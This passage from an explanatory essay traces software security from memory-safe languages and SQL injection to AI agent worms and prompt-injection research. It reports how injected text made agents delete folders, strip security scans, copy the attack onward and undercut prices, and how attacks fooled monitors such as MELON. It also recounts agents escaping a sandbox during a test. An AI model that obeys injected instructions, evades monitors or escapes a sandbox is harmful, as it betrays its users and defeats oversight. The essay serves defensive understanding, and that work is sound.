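The C and C++ figure is harder to interpret. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) counted only 6.6 reported vulnerabilities of all kinds per million lines of OpenBSD, which is written in C. Against that rate, Rust's advantage would shrink from 5,000-fold to about 33-fold. OpenBSD's developers were unusually careful, and the count ended in 2005, when searching was less intensive and tools were weaker. Rust comes out well ahead of both C figures, but they differ by a factor of 150, so the size of its advantage depends heavily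 on who was searching and what they counted.

Google's figures on rollbacks and reviews compare changes of similar size by Android's own developers, many of whom write both languages. But the choice of language was not random. If teams tend to choose Rust for new, self-contained components, their changes will be easier to review and less likely to break something else. Google also promotes Rust and gave the Rust Foundation a million dollars in 2024. The difference in rollbacks has lasted for three years and appears for changes of every size, so it is unlikely to be a fluke. It seems safe to conclude that Rust did not slow Google's developers down, though how much it sped them up is uncertain.

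For 2026 there is a count of vulnerabilities, but no comparable figure for the share that are memory errors. *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the most severe of these flaws let an attacker run code remotely without any action by the user. Because the total includes flaws of every kind, it can't show whether the share of memory errors has kept falling.

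### Why changing only new code works

Most of Android's code was still in memory-unsafe languages in 2024. Google left it largely alone except to fix bugs, and argued that this was enough because flaws in old code gradually disappear as people find and repair them. If programmers add no new ones, the number left after *t* years is

N(t) = N₀ · e^(−t/λ)

where N₀ is the number at the start and λ is the average time in years that a flaw survives. Google's simulation used 2.5 years, based on its own projects. Alexopoulos and colleagues estimated 4.1 years from more than 5,000 flaws in 11 open-source projects. Starting with 1,000 flaws, the formula gives:

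| Years without new flaws | Left if λ = 2.5 | Left if λ = 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 135 | 295 |
| 10 | 18 | 87 |

The formula also explains why patching alone made so little progress. If there are 1,000 flaws and they survive 2.5 years on average, people find about 400 a year. If programmers add another 400 each year, the total stays at 1,000 however diligently the vendor patches. A vendor that writes its new code in a safe language stops adding memory errors, so the same patching effort begins to reduce the total.

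Researchers once disagreed about whether old code improves. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a program at a constant rate for years, in which case patching them would hardly improve the software. Ozment and Schechter responded with better data on when each flaw entered the code. They traced 140 vulnerabilities reported in OpenBSD between 1998 and 2005 and found that 87 were already in the version the study started from. Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second.

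The decline was slow. Half of the original flaws that people found took at least 2.6 years to find. Google's formula did not fit the data, and the model that did fit implied that people had found about two-thirds of the original flaws after seven and a half years. With Google's 2.5-year average, they would have found 95 percent. The decline may have been slow partly because OpenBSD's developers had audited the code thoroughly before the study began, which would have removed the flaws that were easiest to find. Ozment and Schechter couldn't measure how hard people were searching, so part of the decline might reflect a loss of interest.

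A later study strengthens the case for changing the language. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added Firefox. It found that both programs became safer with age, but that "today's developers do not necessarily produce more secure code". The improvement came from repairs to old code. A safe language helps with new code, which two decades of experience did not reliably improve.

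Alexopoulos and colleagues are more cautious than Google, which cites their study. The flaws that projects fixed got older by about 43 days a year on average. The researchers think the projects were more likely adding flaws at least as fast as they removed them than running out of recent flaws to fix. The code was mostly C and C++, so this finding doesn't contradict Google's argument. More generally, researchers can measure the lifetimes only of flaws that someone has found, so the true decline may be slower than the formula predicts.

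Old code can also remain dangerous for a long time in places that are hard to search. A phone's modem, which connects it to the mobile network, processes complicated data from strangers. In April 2026, Google's *Bringing Rust to the Pixel Baseband* described how the company had replaced one risky part of the Pixel 10's modem software with a Rust version. That part handles DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. In Help Net Security's *Google makes it harder to exploit Pixel 10 modem firmware*, a Google engineer warned that other critical memory errors may remain in the surrounding tens of megabytes of code.

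### Why did it take so long?

Both the problem and the basic remedy predate 1995. *Secure by Design* (2024), by Google's security engineers, traces the first report of memory-safety vulnerabilities to 1972. The programming language Lisp had a garbage collector even earlier, around 1960.

Speed and memory use were serious obstacles to writing some software in memory-safe languages. A PC in 1995 had a few megabytes of memory, and a garbage collector would have taken some of it. Even in 2019, Microsoft called C++ "blisteringly fast" and praised its low memory use. Modems have to respond in real time, and TechSpot notes that they can't tolerate a garbage collector's pauses. Ada, a language from the early 1980s, checked buffer bounds without a garbage collector, but it didn't fully prevent use-after-free bugs and remained mostly in fields such as defence and aviation. Until Rust's first stable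 version came out in 2015, someone writing an operating system had no widely used language that offered both full memory safety and the control of C.

That doesn't explain why so much ordinary software was also written in C and C++. An email program doesn't need to respond within microseconds. The incentives Anderson described probably mattered more here, since buyers notice when a program is slow but can't tell whether it is free of memory errors.

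Existing code also held companies back. A vendor with millions of lines of C++ can't stop work for years to rewrite them, though AI tools may make this cheaper. If it writes only new code in another language, it has to connect the two, and the Chromium project lists the work this takes as a drawback. Google made connecting them a priority and built tools that let Rust and C++ code call each other. Without these tools, a policy of using Rust only for new code would have been much harder to follow.

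Developers also had to learn the language. Rust's advantage in review time grew considerably between 2023 and 2024, and Vander Stoep suspects this was because the Android team had become better at Rust. If so, Google's developers spent several years learning before the company saw the full benefit, and a small company might not be able to wait that long.

Memory-safe languages have since spread to Amazon, Facebook, Microsoft and the Linux kernel, according to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The agency accepts that different products need different mixtures of safe languages, hardware protections and improvements to C and C++, but warns manufacturers not to put the problem off for another decade.

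### When the safe way is also the easier way

Google regards memory safety as one case of Safe Coding, its general method for eliminating whole classes of flaws. The aim is to build safety rules into the language and tools so that developers can't break them by accident. Google says it had already done this with cross-site scripting, in which a website displays one visitor's text in a way that makes it run as a program in another visitor's browser. If the only convenient way to put text on a page is a function that first makes the text harmless, developers no longer have to remember that step.

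The SDL required thousands of developers to follow the rules every day while also delivering features. Microsoft argues that a safe language shifts this burden to its designers. Every program in the language benefits once they get the rules right, whereas reviewers and testers have to start again with each change.

A safe option isn't enough if programmers can leave it out, as they can with span in C++. Rust checks access by default, and a developer who wants to avoid the checks has to mark the code as unsafe and justify it to reviewers. Google's developers also seem to have had fewer rollbacks and faster reviews with Rust. That gives a company a reason to adopt Rust even if it bears little of the harm from insecure software.

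The method needs a rule precise enough for a machine to enforce. A machine can enforce "nothing may use this memory after its release," but it can't enforce "show this document only to people who ought to see it" until someone specifies who those people are. Writing an AI agent's scaffolding in Rust would prevent nearly all buffer overflows in that code, but the compiler couldn't determine whether the model will obey an instruction in an email.

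## How insecure are AI agents as shipped, and have they had their worms?

If an AI agent follows an instruction hidden in an email, the harm depends on what the agent has permission to do. An agent that can only draft replies might embarrass its user, but one that can run commands could give a stranger control of the computer. Default settings therefore matter as much for agents as they did for Windows.

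### What OpenClaw permits when nobody changes a setting

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examined the open-source agent OpenClaw, which had more than 40,000 active installations by April 2026, according to the project's own telemetry. OpenClaw works with over 50 messaging services, and it can run commands, operate a browser and change files on its owner's computer. By default, the model decides when to do these things. No other code checks its decisions, and the owner doesn't have to confirm them.

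At the start of each session, OpenClaw loads text files containing its rules, personality and memories. It trusts them all equally and doesn't check who last changed them. Owners can also install "skills", add-ons that anyone can publish on a marketplace called ClawHub. The marketplace scans them for malware but doesn't require a person to review them.

OpenClaw lets an owner restrict which commands the agent may run, or use a sandbox that keeps its tools away from the computer's real files, but both protections are off by default. Prompt injection had been a known attack for more than two years when OpenClaw came out, so an owner who kept the default settings was exposed to it from the first day.

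Other makers chose differently. Hermes Agent, a similar program from Nous Research, checks each new skill against more than 65 rules before installing it and blocks links to the owner's private network. Microsoft ships the agent features in Windows switched off.

### Do owners turn the protections on?

Zhang and colleagues looked for OpenClaw settings files on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. On 27 April 2026 they found 104 files. Fourteen belonged to active deployments, 36 were backups of settings that people had used, and most of the others were templates for people to copy. After removing duplicates and unreadable files, the researchers had 82 left:

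| Type of file | Number | Limits on commands | Sandbox on | Login required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active deployments | 14 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Users' backups | 36 | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| Templates for running OpenClaw in a container | 7 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| All readable files | 82 | 3 | 0 | 51 |

The last column refers to gateway authentication, which controls who can connect to the agent. The owners of 29 backups had turned it on, so they had given security some thought. But authentication doesn't stop prompt injection, because the malicious text arrives in a message or web page that the agent reads while working for its legitimate owner.

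These files are not a random sample of OpenClaw's users. People who publish their settings may be more careless than other users or more skilled, so the direction of the bias is unclear. The sample also leaves out companies that run agents on private systems. And a settings file doesn't show every precaution. For example, running OpenClaw on a spare computer limits the damage it can do, but the file doesn't show that.

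The samples are also small. Even if the 36 backups were a random sample, up to 9.7 percent of all such users could have the sandbox on (the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval). For the 14 active deployments, the upper end is 23 percent. The survey is good evidence that few people who publish their settings use the sandbox, and weaker evidence about everyone else.

Templates make the problem worse because people copy them. The researchers also examined 393 templates for the file that describes an agent's personality and limits. Slightly more than half (216) contained no security instructions at all. The others mostly had rules about privacy, such as never recording passwords. Hardly any told the agent to protect its own instruction files. (The paper says "zero" in one place and "fewer than 5" in another.)

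### Why the protections stay off

The paper argues that people give up on security features because using them is too much trouble. It cites 14 GitHub complaints from February to April 2026 about OpenClaw's approval system, which asks the owner before running a command. One owner spent 20 to 30 minutes a day on approvals, which would add up to 83 to 125 hours over 250 working days, and then chose a weaker setting.

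That is one person's experience, and some of the other complaints are about faults in the system. One user chose "Always Allow" for a harmless command that displays the user's name, and OpenClaw then permitted the whole command shell, which can run any other command. Another user found that a security setting had no effect in a version from March. Such faults could lead people to distrust a protection even if it took up none of their time.

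The complaints also don't explain why nobody in the sample used the sandbox, which works without approval prompts. Many owners may not have known about it, since it is less prominent in OpenClaw's documentation than the limits on commands. In that case, turning the sandbox on by default would help far more than telling people to be careful.

### A worm in a closed network

To find out what these defaults allow, Zhang and colleagues built a self-copying attack and tested it on unmodified copies of OpenClaw in an isolated network. In 63 percent of 2,250 trials, the attack persisted in an agent, carried out its instructions and spread to another agent.

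The attack's success rate ranged from 40 percent when Kimi-K2.5 controlled the agent to 84 percent when Minimax-M2.5 did. Four of the five models came from Chinese developers, so the average may not apply to the strongest American ones. The attack worked best when it arrived as a skill, succeeding 82 percent of the time. A separate test used chains of up to five agents. The attack usually got through most of the chain, but it spread less far when each model had to write out the text again, because the wording became vaguer with each copy.

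The researchers expect slower spread in real use because their test channels were quiet. In a busy group chat, the malicious message would compete with many others, and a person might notice an odd request and step in. The tests also used fixed wording, which other models might accept more or less often.

They then tested several defences with four of the models, including written warnings in the agent's instruction files. General advice to be careful reduced the attack success rate from 65 to 55 percent, and a rule to treat outside content only as data brought it to 53 percent. The most specific rules, which forbade the agent to change its own instructions at a stranger's request, still left it at 37 percent. The models read the warning and the attack in the same file and often followed the attack because it gave more concrete steps.

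The built-in protections gave very different results:

| Protection | Attack took lasting hold | Its instructions ran | It passed itself on | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% | 65% |
| Limits on commands | 75% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The limits on commands stopped the attack from doing harm on the agents' own computers, as the last column shows, but most agents were still infected and passed it on. Their owners would have no reason to suspect anything. As in Varian's remark about antivirus software, the protection benefits the person who turns it on and does little for anyone else.

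The sandbox stopped the attack from spreading with every model and by every route. Tools inside it work on temporary copies of files, which disappear when the session ends, so the attack can't make a lasting change. This protection works even if the model doesn't recognise the attack, but only if the attack can't escape the sandbox and needs a lasting change to spread.

### How far could it spread?

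Zhang and colleagues also estimated what such a worm might do to all 40,000 installations. Their model resembles the equation for Code Red, with an extra term for owners who clean their agents:

da/dt = β · a · (1 − a) − γ · a

Here *a* is the share of agents infected, β is the rate at which the worm spreads and γ is the rate at which owners remove it. A cleaned agent can catch it again. If β is larger than γ, the infected share settles at 1 − γ/β, and otherwise the worm dies out.

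The researchers assumed that each agent meets five others per cycle, or round of exchanges, and that owners clean 5 percent of infected agents per cycle. With a success rate of 63 percent, the infection rate β is about 1.42 and the cleaning rate γ is about 0.05, so the worm would end up in 96 percent of agents. Even if owners cleaned half of the infected agents each cycle, about 51 percent of all agents would still have it.

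These percentages depend heavily on the assumed five contacts. The paper's formulas imply that, with 5 percent cleaning, the worm would die out if an agent met another less than about once every 12 cycles. Many people use an agent only for their own mail and files, where it may rarely meet another agent. Others put theirs in group chats or on Moltbook, a social network for agents. The calculation also assumes that every agent is equally easy to infect and equally likely to meet any other. It is therefore better evidence that occasional cleaning can't stop a worm among closely connected agents than of what would happen to OpenClaw's users as a whole.

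### The other kind of AI worm

The worm described above is text that spreads by making agents repeat it, so it can't infect a computer without an agent. People also use the term "AI worm" for malware that uses a language model to work out how to break into computers, including ones whose owners have never used an agent.

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm of the second kind and released it in an isolated network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices. The researchers had given the machines weaknesses that are common in company networks. Unlike Code Red, which could use only the flaw its author had chosen, this worm examined each machine, planned an attack for it and tried something else if the first attempt failed. It ran on an openly available model that needs only one graphics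 processor, and it installed the model on captured machines that had a suitable processor, so no AI company could stop it by closing an account.

In 15 seven-day runs, the worm took control of an average of 23.1 of the network's 33 machines, or 70 percent, and copied itself to 20.4. (The paper gives the share of the network as 73.8 percent, but that is 23.1 divided by 31.3, the number of weaknesses the worm found.) The worm also read published warnings about three flaws that became public only after the model's training ended, and used them to exploit those flaws.

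It was much slower than earlier worms, taking a week to spread to about 20 machines. But patching one flaw would hardly have stopped it, because it could look for another. The researchers deliberately left out features that would help it hide, so a criminal's version might be harder to detect. Because the weaknesses were planted, we can infer little from the 70 percent about a well-maintained network.

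Safer defaults for agents would not protect the machines in Guan and colleagues' network, whose owners would need to patch faster and separate computers from one another more strictly. Even on a fully patched computer, an agent can still follow instructions in a stranger's email.

### OpenAI's self-copying injections

The idea of text that makes a model repeat it predates 2026. Dark Reading's *Zero-Click GenAI Worm Spreads Malware, Poisoning Models* describes a laboratory demonstration by three Israeli researchers and traces the problem to the same overlap of data and control that the Morris worm exploited. Zhang and colleagues note that the demonstration used simplified email assistants and never gained lasting control of an agent.

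On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had found self-replicating prompt injections for its own models. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) dates the discovery to 27 June. OpenAI found them with GPT-Red, an automated system that searches for attacks and that it also uses to train its models to resist them. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade report, OpenAI had deliberately given GPT-Red the additional goal of making the target repeat the injection where others could read it.

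In the simplest case, a user asked an agent to answer an email from a personal trainer's assistant. The email contained hidden instructions to reply in Spanish and quote the whole message. The agent did both, so its reply contained the hidden instructions too. In more harmful cases, one agent deleted a folder of reports before copying the attack into a file, and another removed a security scan from a program's build instructions.

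All this happened in simulations. The email and file attacks worked against experimental models based on GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, but a more complicated attack through Slack worked against GPT-5.5. As Cross points out, the examples show one agent reproducing the text, not a chain of agents infecting one another, so they are weaker evidence of spread than the OpenClaw tests. But they show that the problem also affects a leading American company's models.

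The attack on OpenClaw had to change the agent's files, and the sandbox prevented that. In the email case, the injection goes out in an ordinary reply that the user asked the agent to send, so a barrier around the computer's files wouldn't stop it.

### Has an agent worm spread outside a test?

By late September 2026 there was no known case. *OpenAI 上线新站披露多起智能体失控事件* (杨, 2026) quotes OpenAI's researchers as saying they published their finding because the type of attack was new, not because it had caused an incident. CBINEWS reports that OpenAI had seen no sign of these injections outside its training environments. But OpenAI can't see what happens in most private mailboxes or in agents that run on other companies' models, so it could have missed a small outbreak.

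Some real incidents had parts of what such a worm would need. The closest involved Cline, an open-source coding agent. Its developers used another agent to sort bug reports, which anyone could submit. In February 2026, the security researcher Adnan Khan showed that an attacker could use text in a bug report to take over the sorting agent and then obtain the credentials used to publish Cline. On 17 February, somebody used a stolen credential to release an unauthorized update that installed OpenClaw on users' computers without asking them.

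People and automated systems downloaded the update about 4,000 times in the eight hours before Cline replaced it. The direct harm seems to have been small, because the program it installed, OpenClaw, is legitimate. A more malicious attacker could have installed malware instead. The incident wasn't a worm, because the affected computers didn't pass anything on to others.

The Shai-Hulud attacks did involve real worms. They spread through npm, a public collection of reusable JavaScript code packages. The first, in September 2025, stole the credentials of programmers who installed an infected package and used them to infect the packages those programmers had published. It reached more than 500 packages. A second version followed in November. Trust Wallet, which makes software for storing cryptocurrency, later linked that version to the theft of about $8.5 million from its users.

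In February 2026 the security company Socket described a worm that imitated earlier ones but also targeted coding agents, including Claude Code and Cursor. It added a malicious tool to the agents' settings, with hidden instructions telling them to collect passwords and keys. The worm used the agents to help it steal, but it spread through packages and stolen credentials, as the earlier worms had, and didn't need an agent to do so.

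The most serious agent incident that OpenAI had disclosed by then happened in July 2026, when agents in one of its own security tests escaped from their sandbox through a previously unknown flaw and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No outsider had hijacked the agents with a hidden instruction. Cross reports that investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, spread over roughly four and a half days. The case is a reason to be cautious about relying on a sandbox alone.

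### Would an agent worm do what Code Red did?

Code Red was easy to notice because it probed internet addresses at random. A worm made of text would travel through private emails and group chats, where outsiders can't count the infections. Its effects might also be hard to recognise. Someone would soon notice a deleted folder, but a missing security scan could go undetected until an attacker took advantage of it months later. Agents that can run only certain commands might pass the worm on with no visible effect.

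Large bills could make a worm visible sooner. Owners typically pay for a model by the amount of text it processes, and one version of the attack on OpenClaw was designed to waste computing power. Slammer's traffic alone made it conspicuous, and a worm that ran up large bills for thousands of owners would be just as hard to ignore.

Blame would be harder to assign than in 2001, when nearly all the victims used Microsoft's products. After an outbreak among OpenClaw users, the project could blame owners for leaving the sandbox off, and owners could blame the default setting. Both could blame the company whose model followed the malicious instructions, or the marketplace that distributed the skill. Volunteers who give a program away also have no sales to lose, whereas Gates had to worry about customers for .NET.

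Model companies can lose customers. OpenClaw works with many models, so its owners can switch suppliers far more easily than a business in 2001 could replace its web server. Advice like Gartner's might therefore work quickly if buyers could compare how well models resist such attacks. But even against the most resistant of the five models in the OpenClaw tests, the attack succeeded 40 percent of the time.

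The variety of products offers some protection. When Zhang and colleagues tried their attack on Hermes, its scanner blocked the original version every time. An adapted version succeeded in 57 percent of 60 trials, compared with 91 percent on OpenClaw with the same model and a similar route. A worm written for one agent may therefore fail on another. But Hermes can run the same models as OpenClaw and install skills from the same marketplace, so the two are not fully separate. A disadvantage of variety, which Budd saw in 2012, is that no single executive can order improvements for nearly everyone.

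OpenClaw does meet one condition from 2001, because its developers already have a remedy for this particular attack. They could turn the sandbox on by default in the next release, as Microsoft did with the Windows XP firewall in 2004, and Zhang and colleagues recommend doing so. Some owners would object, since many people install an agent to change files on their computer, and a sandboxed agent can't do that permanently. Microsoft accepted a similar drawback only after the Blaster worm.

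AI companies have had more warning than Microsoft had. OpenAI published its finding on a new website, along with other reports of misbehaving models. It did so 90 days after making the finding, without waiting for an outbreak. OpenAI says it will respond by training future models against self-copying text, but it is unclear how much of the problem training can remove.

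## Can prompt injection be fixed as earlier injection bugs were?

SQL injection looks much like prompt injection, and web developers have largely got rid of it. SQL is the language most programs use to query a database. In an SQL injection, a visitor types part of a database command into a form on a website, and the database carries it out. The researcher Jeff Forristal documented the first case in 1998, according to Malwarebytes. If the remedy that worked for databases also worked for AI agents, their makers would only have to adopt it.

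### How a visitor hijacks a database query

Suppose an online shop lets customers look up an order by typing a secret code. The program builds its database command by joining a fixed beginning, whatever the visitor typed and a closing quotation mark. If the visitor types K7Q2, the database receives this:

```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE code = 'K7Q2'
```

An attacker instead types `x' OR 'a' = 'a`, and the same program produces:

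```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE code = 'x' OR 'a' = 'a'
```

The attacker's first quotation mark ends the code early, so the database reads the rest of the input as part of the command. Because "a" always equals "a", the condition is true for every order, so the site displays them all.

The remedy is a parameterised query, which has a placeholder where the visitor's text belongs:

```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE code = ?
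```

The program sends the visitor's text separately. The database interprets the command before filling in the placeholder, so it can only compare the text with the stored codes. It looks for an order whose code is literally `x' OR 'a' = 'a` and finds none.

This works for every text an attacker could type, because it doesn't depend on recognising attacks. Rust similarly removes a whole class of memory errors. But programmers can still join text the old way, and many did for years. Attacks peaked around 2010, twelve years after Forristal's report. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims.

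### Why a language model has no placeholder

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, warned developers not to expect a similar remedy for prompt injection. The argument comes from its technical director for platforms research, David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. (The agency doesn't publish most of its staff's surnames.)

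David C's example is a recruitment program that asks a model to score how well a CV meets the employer's requirements. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. This resembles the order form case in that data turns into a command. However, a database has separate procedures for commands and values, while a language model has a single procedure for all text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from all the previous ones, including those in the employer's request and the candidate's hidden text.

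AI companies' software labels which text in the sequence came from the developer, the user or a tool, and the companies train the model to give priority to the more trusted sources, an arrangement called the instruction hierarchy. Even if the labels are accurate, the model has to respect them. Training makes this likely but doesn't guarantee it, whereas a database can't treat the text in a placeholder as a command. David C describes such methods as overlaying the concepts of instruction and data on a technology that doesn't distinguish between them.

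Even with better labels, an agent would have to let outside text influence it in ways nobody specified in advance, whereas the shop's database uses the visitor's text in exactly one way. A programmer who asks an agent to install some software wants it to follow the installation instructions that come with the software. Those instructions are outside content, and so is a malicious instruction among them to upload the programmer's passwords. The agent has to judge which instructions the programmer would want it to follow.

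David C therefore prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy by making the program check who is asking, but David C thinks they can only reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack on a language model. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

The NCSC took a similar position in May 2026, when it issued *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* with agencies from the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In the text on the website of ASD's ACSC, the Australian agency, they ask organisations to consider other solutions for repetitive tasks, since these may carry less risk than an agent.

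The argument from tokens is a convincing reason to think that no model can be guaranteed to resist prompt injection. It doesn't establish how often a well-trained model will fail, and David C writes only that prompt injection "may never" be totally mitigated. A model that failed once in a billion attempts would also lack a guarantee, but few people would worry about it. Experiments are needed to find out how close models can get to that rate.

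### Twelve defences against a determined attacker

For some years the experiments looked encouraging, because researchers tested each defence with a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues repeated the tests with adaptive attacks, which are designed or revised with knowledge of the defence. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

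The researchers tested 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks, in which the user is the one trying to make a model break its maker's rules. Their automated attacks all worked in roughly the same way. A program proposed several wordings, tried them on the defended model, scored the results, and used the most promising wordings to write the next batch. They also held a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

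| Defence | How it works | Result with fixed attacks | Result with adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to concentrate on it | As few as 1% succeed | Over 95% succeed |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | As few as 1% succeed | Over 95% succeed |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% succeed | 96% succeed |
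| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the outside text distracts a model from repeating a secret key | Almost none escape detection | All escape detection |

Four other defences used a separate model to screen text for attacks. Adaptive attacks got past three of these more than 90 percent of the time and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71 percent of the time. Many of the successful attacks looked like ordinary office messages. One said that under a new company policy, anyone who rescheduled a meeting had to delete a certain temporary file. A filter strict enough to block such messages would also block a lot of genuine mail.

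MELON, one of the cleverer defences, runs each task twice. In the second run it replaces the user's request with a request to summarise the tools' output. If the model still takes the same action, the action must have been prompted by that output, so MELON raises an alarm. The attack succeeded 76 percent of the time when the attacking program had no information about how MELON worked. Given that information, the program added a note telling any system that was only summarising the text to ignore the attack's instructions. The model then didn't repeat the action in the second run, which avoided the alarm, and the success rate rose to 95 percent.

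*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes an earlier study with similar results. In 2025, Zhan and colleagues tested eight defences against indirect injection, and adaptive attacks beat each one more than half the time.

These attackers had advantages that many criminals lack. Nasr and colleagues gave them large amounts of computing power and, for the screening models, let them see the filter's confidence. They were testing whether a defence could be broken, so the results don't measure the resources a real attack would need. However, the human competitors often had little information, and collectively they succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69 percent. A defence that stops only known wordings still has some value against lazy attackers, as the researchers concede for filters.

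MetaSecAlign's failure does not show that training is useless, because its developers trained it on attacks prepared in advance. Nasr and colleagues point out that in image recognition, where researchers have studied similar attacks for longer, training gave real protection only when researchers generated new attacks against the model as it learned. OpenAI then tried this method on a very large scale.

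### Training against an attacker that also learns

OpenAI built GPT-Red, the automated attacker that later found the self-copying injections, from its GPT-5.5 model. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes its training alongside several defending models. In each round, GPT-Red receives a goal, such as stealing a password, and may alter one thing the defender will read, such as an email or a search result. It tries different versions on the defender and submits the best one. It earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks, which the defenders then learn from.

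Early in training, GPT-Red mostly wrote crude commands to ignore previous instructions. Later it learned to imitate the defender's reasoning. In one example, it planted a search result that looked like the notes a model writes while working through a problem. The notes included a made-up company policy and a recommended command. The defender treated the notes as its own earlier reasoning and ran the command.

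OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human testers by using scenarios from a public competition to attack an older model, GPT-5.1. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84 percent of the scenarios and the humans in 13 percent, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026). Wallace and colleagues warn that this doesn't make it better than people in general, since people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it would miss. Being able to practise on the target also mattered, since an ordinary GPT-5.5 that had to write its attack without testing it did about as well as the humans.

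GPT-Red also attacked a real system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red sent the agent a message with false details suggesting that a trusted administrator had written it. The agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordered a new item worth over $100 to sell for 50 cents as well, and cancelled another customer's order.

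OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The best-known result is that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct injections, or one in 2,000. But a direct injection arrives in the conversation itself, for instance when a user tries to override the developer's rules. An agent reading a stranger's email faces indirect injection, and here the results were less impressive:

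| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% succeed |
| GPT-Red's indirect injections in the competition scenarios | Under 4% succeed |
| Difficult indirect attacks, and kinds of task, left out of the training | The model resists between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the test |
| Indirect injections that people wrote for the 2025 competition | None succeed |

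The second figure may be up to 80 times the first. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) pointed out the same gap between chat and agents when OpenAI added these results to the model's safety documentation in August.

The improvement is still large. Attacks that imitate the model's reasoning worked about 95 percent of the time on GPT-5.1 and about 4 percent on GPT-5.6. OpenAI also checked that the new model hadn't become safer merely by refusing more legitimate requests. The main weakness of the evidence is that GPT-Red was used both to train GPT-5.6 and, in most of these tests, to evaluate it. The tests on unfamiliar tasks reduce this problem, but GPT-5.6 did worst on those. Wallace and colleagues consider robustness "far from solved".

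### What other tests found

The competition OpenAI borrowed from also covered other companies' models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models from late 2025. The security company Gray Swan ran the competition with British and American government institutes and several AI companies, so it was only partly independent of the companies whose models it tested.

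To win, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it in its final answer. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5 percent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contestants could see the whole conversation before writing their attack, which a stranger sending an email normally can't. More capable models were only slightly more resistant, if at all.

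By autumn 2026 such human-written attacks had almost stopped working on the best models. Fewer than 1 percent of them succeeded against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) found that two automated attackers from earlier research also had no successes against leading models.

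Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, asked whether this meant that the problem was solved. At Google DeepMind, they set 16 copies of a model to work on each of 100 scenarios. The copies worked in pairs, shared notes and could see one another's best attempts. In one scenario, a user books a tutoring session, and the attackers try to make the assistant record invented blood pressure readings in a health app. These are the results when the attacker was Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest model in the study:

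| Model under attack | Scenarios in which it resisted 150 tries | Scenarios in which it resisted all 320 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 1% | 1% |

With any of three weaker Gemini models as the attacker, Gemini 4 Argon resisted 150 tries in all 100 scenarios. A perfect score may therefore reflect the attacker's weakness more than the model's resistance. An unchanged model can also become less resistant after its release because attackers get better tools.

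Kurakin and colleagues switched off the protections that Google adds around its models, so a customer would be safer than these figures suggest. They also chose harmless actions, because a model that recognises theft may refuse to take part even after an injection has fooled it, and they wanted to measure only whether it was fooled. The study may therefore overstate how easily an attacker could get a model to do something obviously harmful. But routine steps, such as listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals, can together make a ransomware attack.

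The study didn't include OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Anthropic's own documentation gives figures for Claude, which vary widely by task. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, 17.8 percent of first attempts worked, and the attacker succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6 percent of cases. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1 percent.

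### What a failure rate of 0.05 percent means

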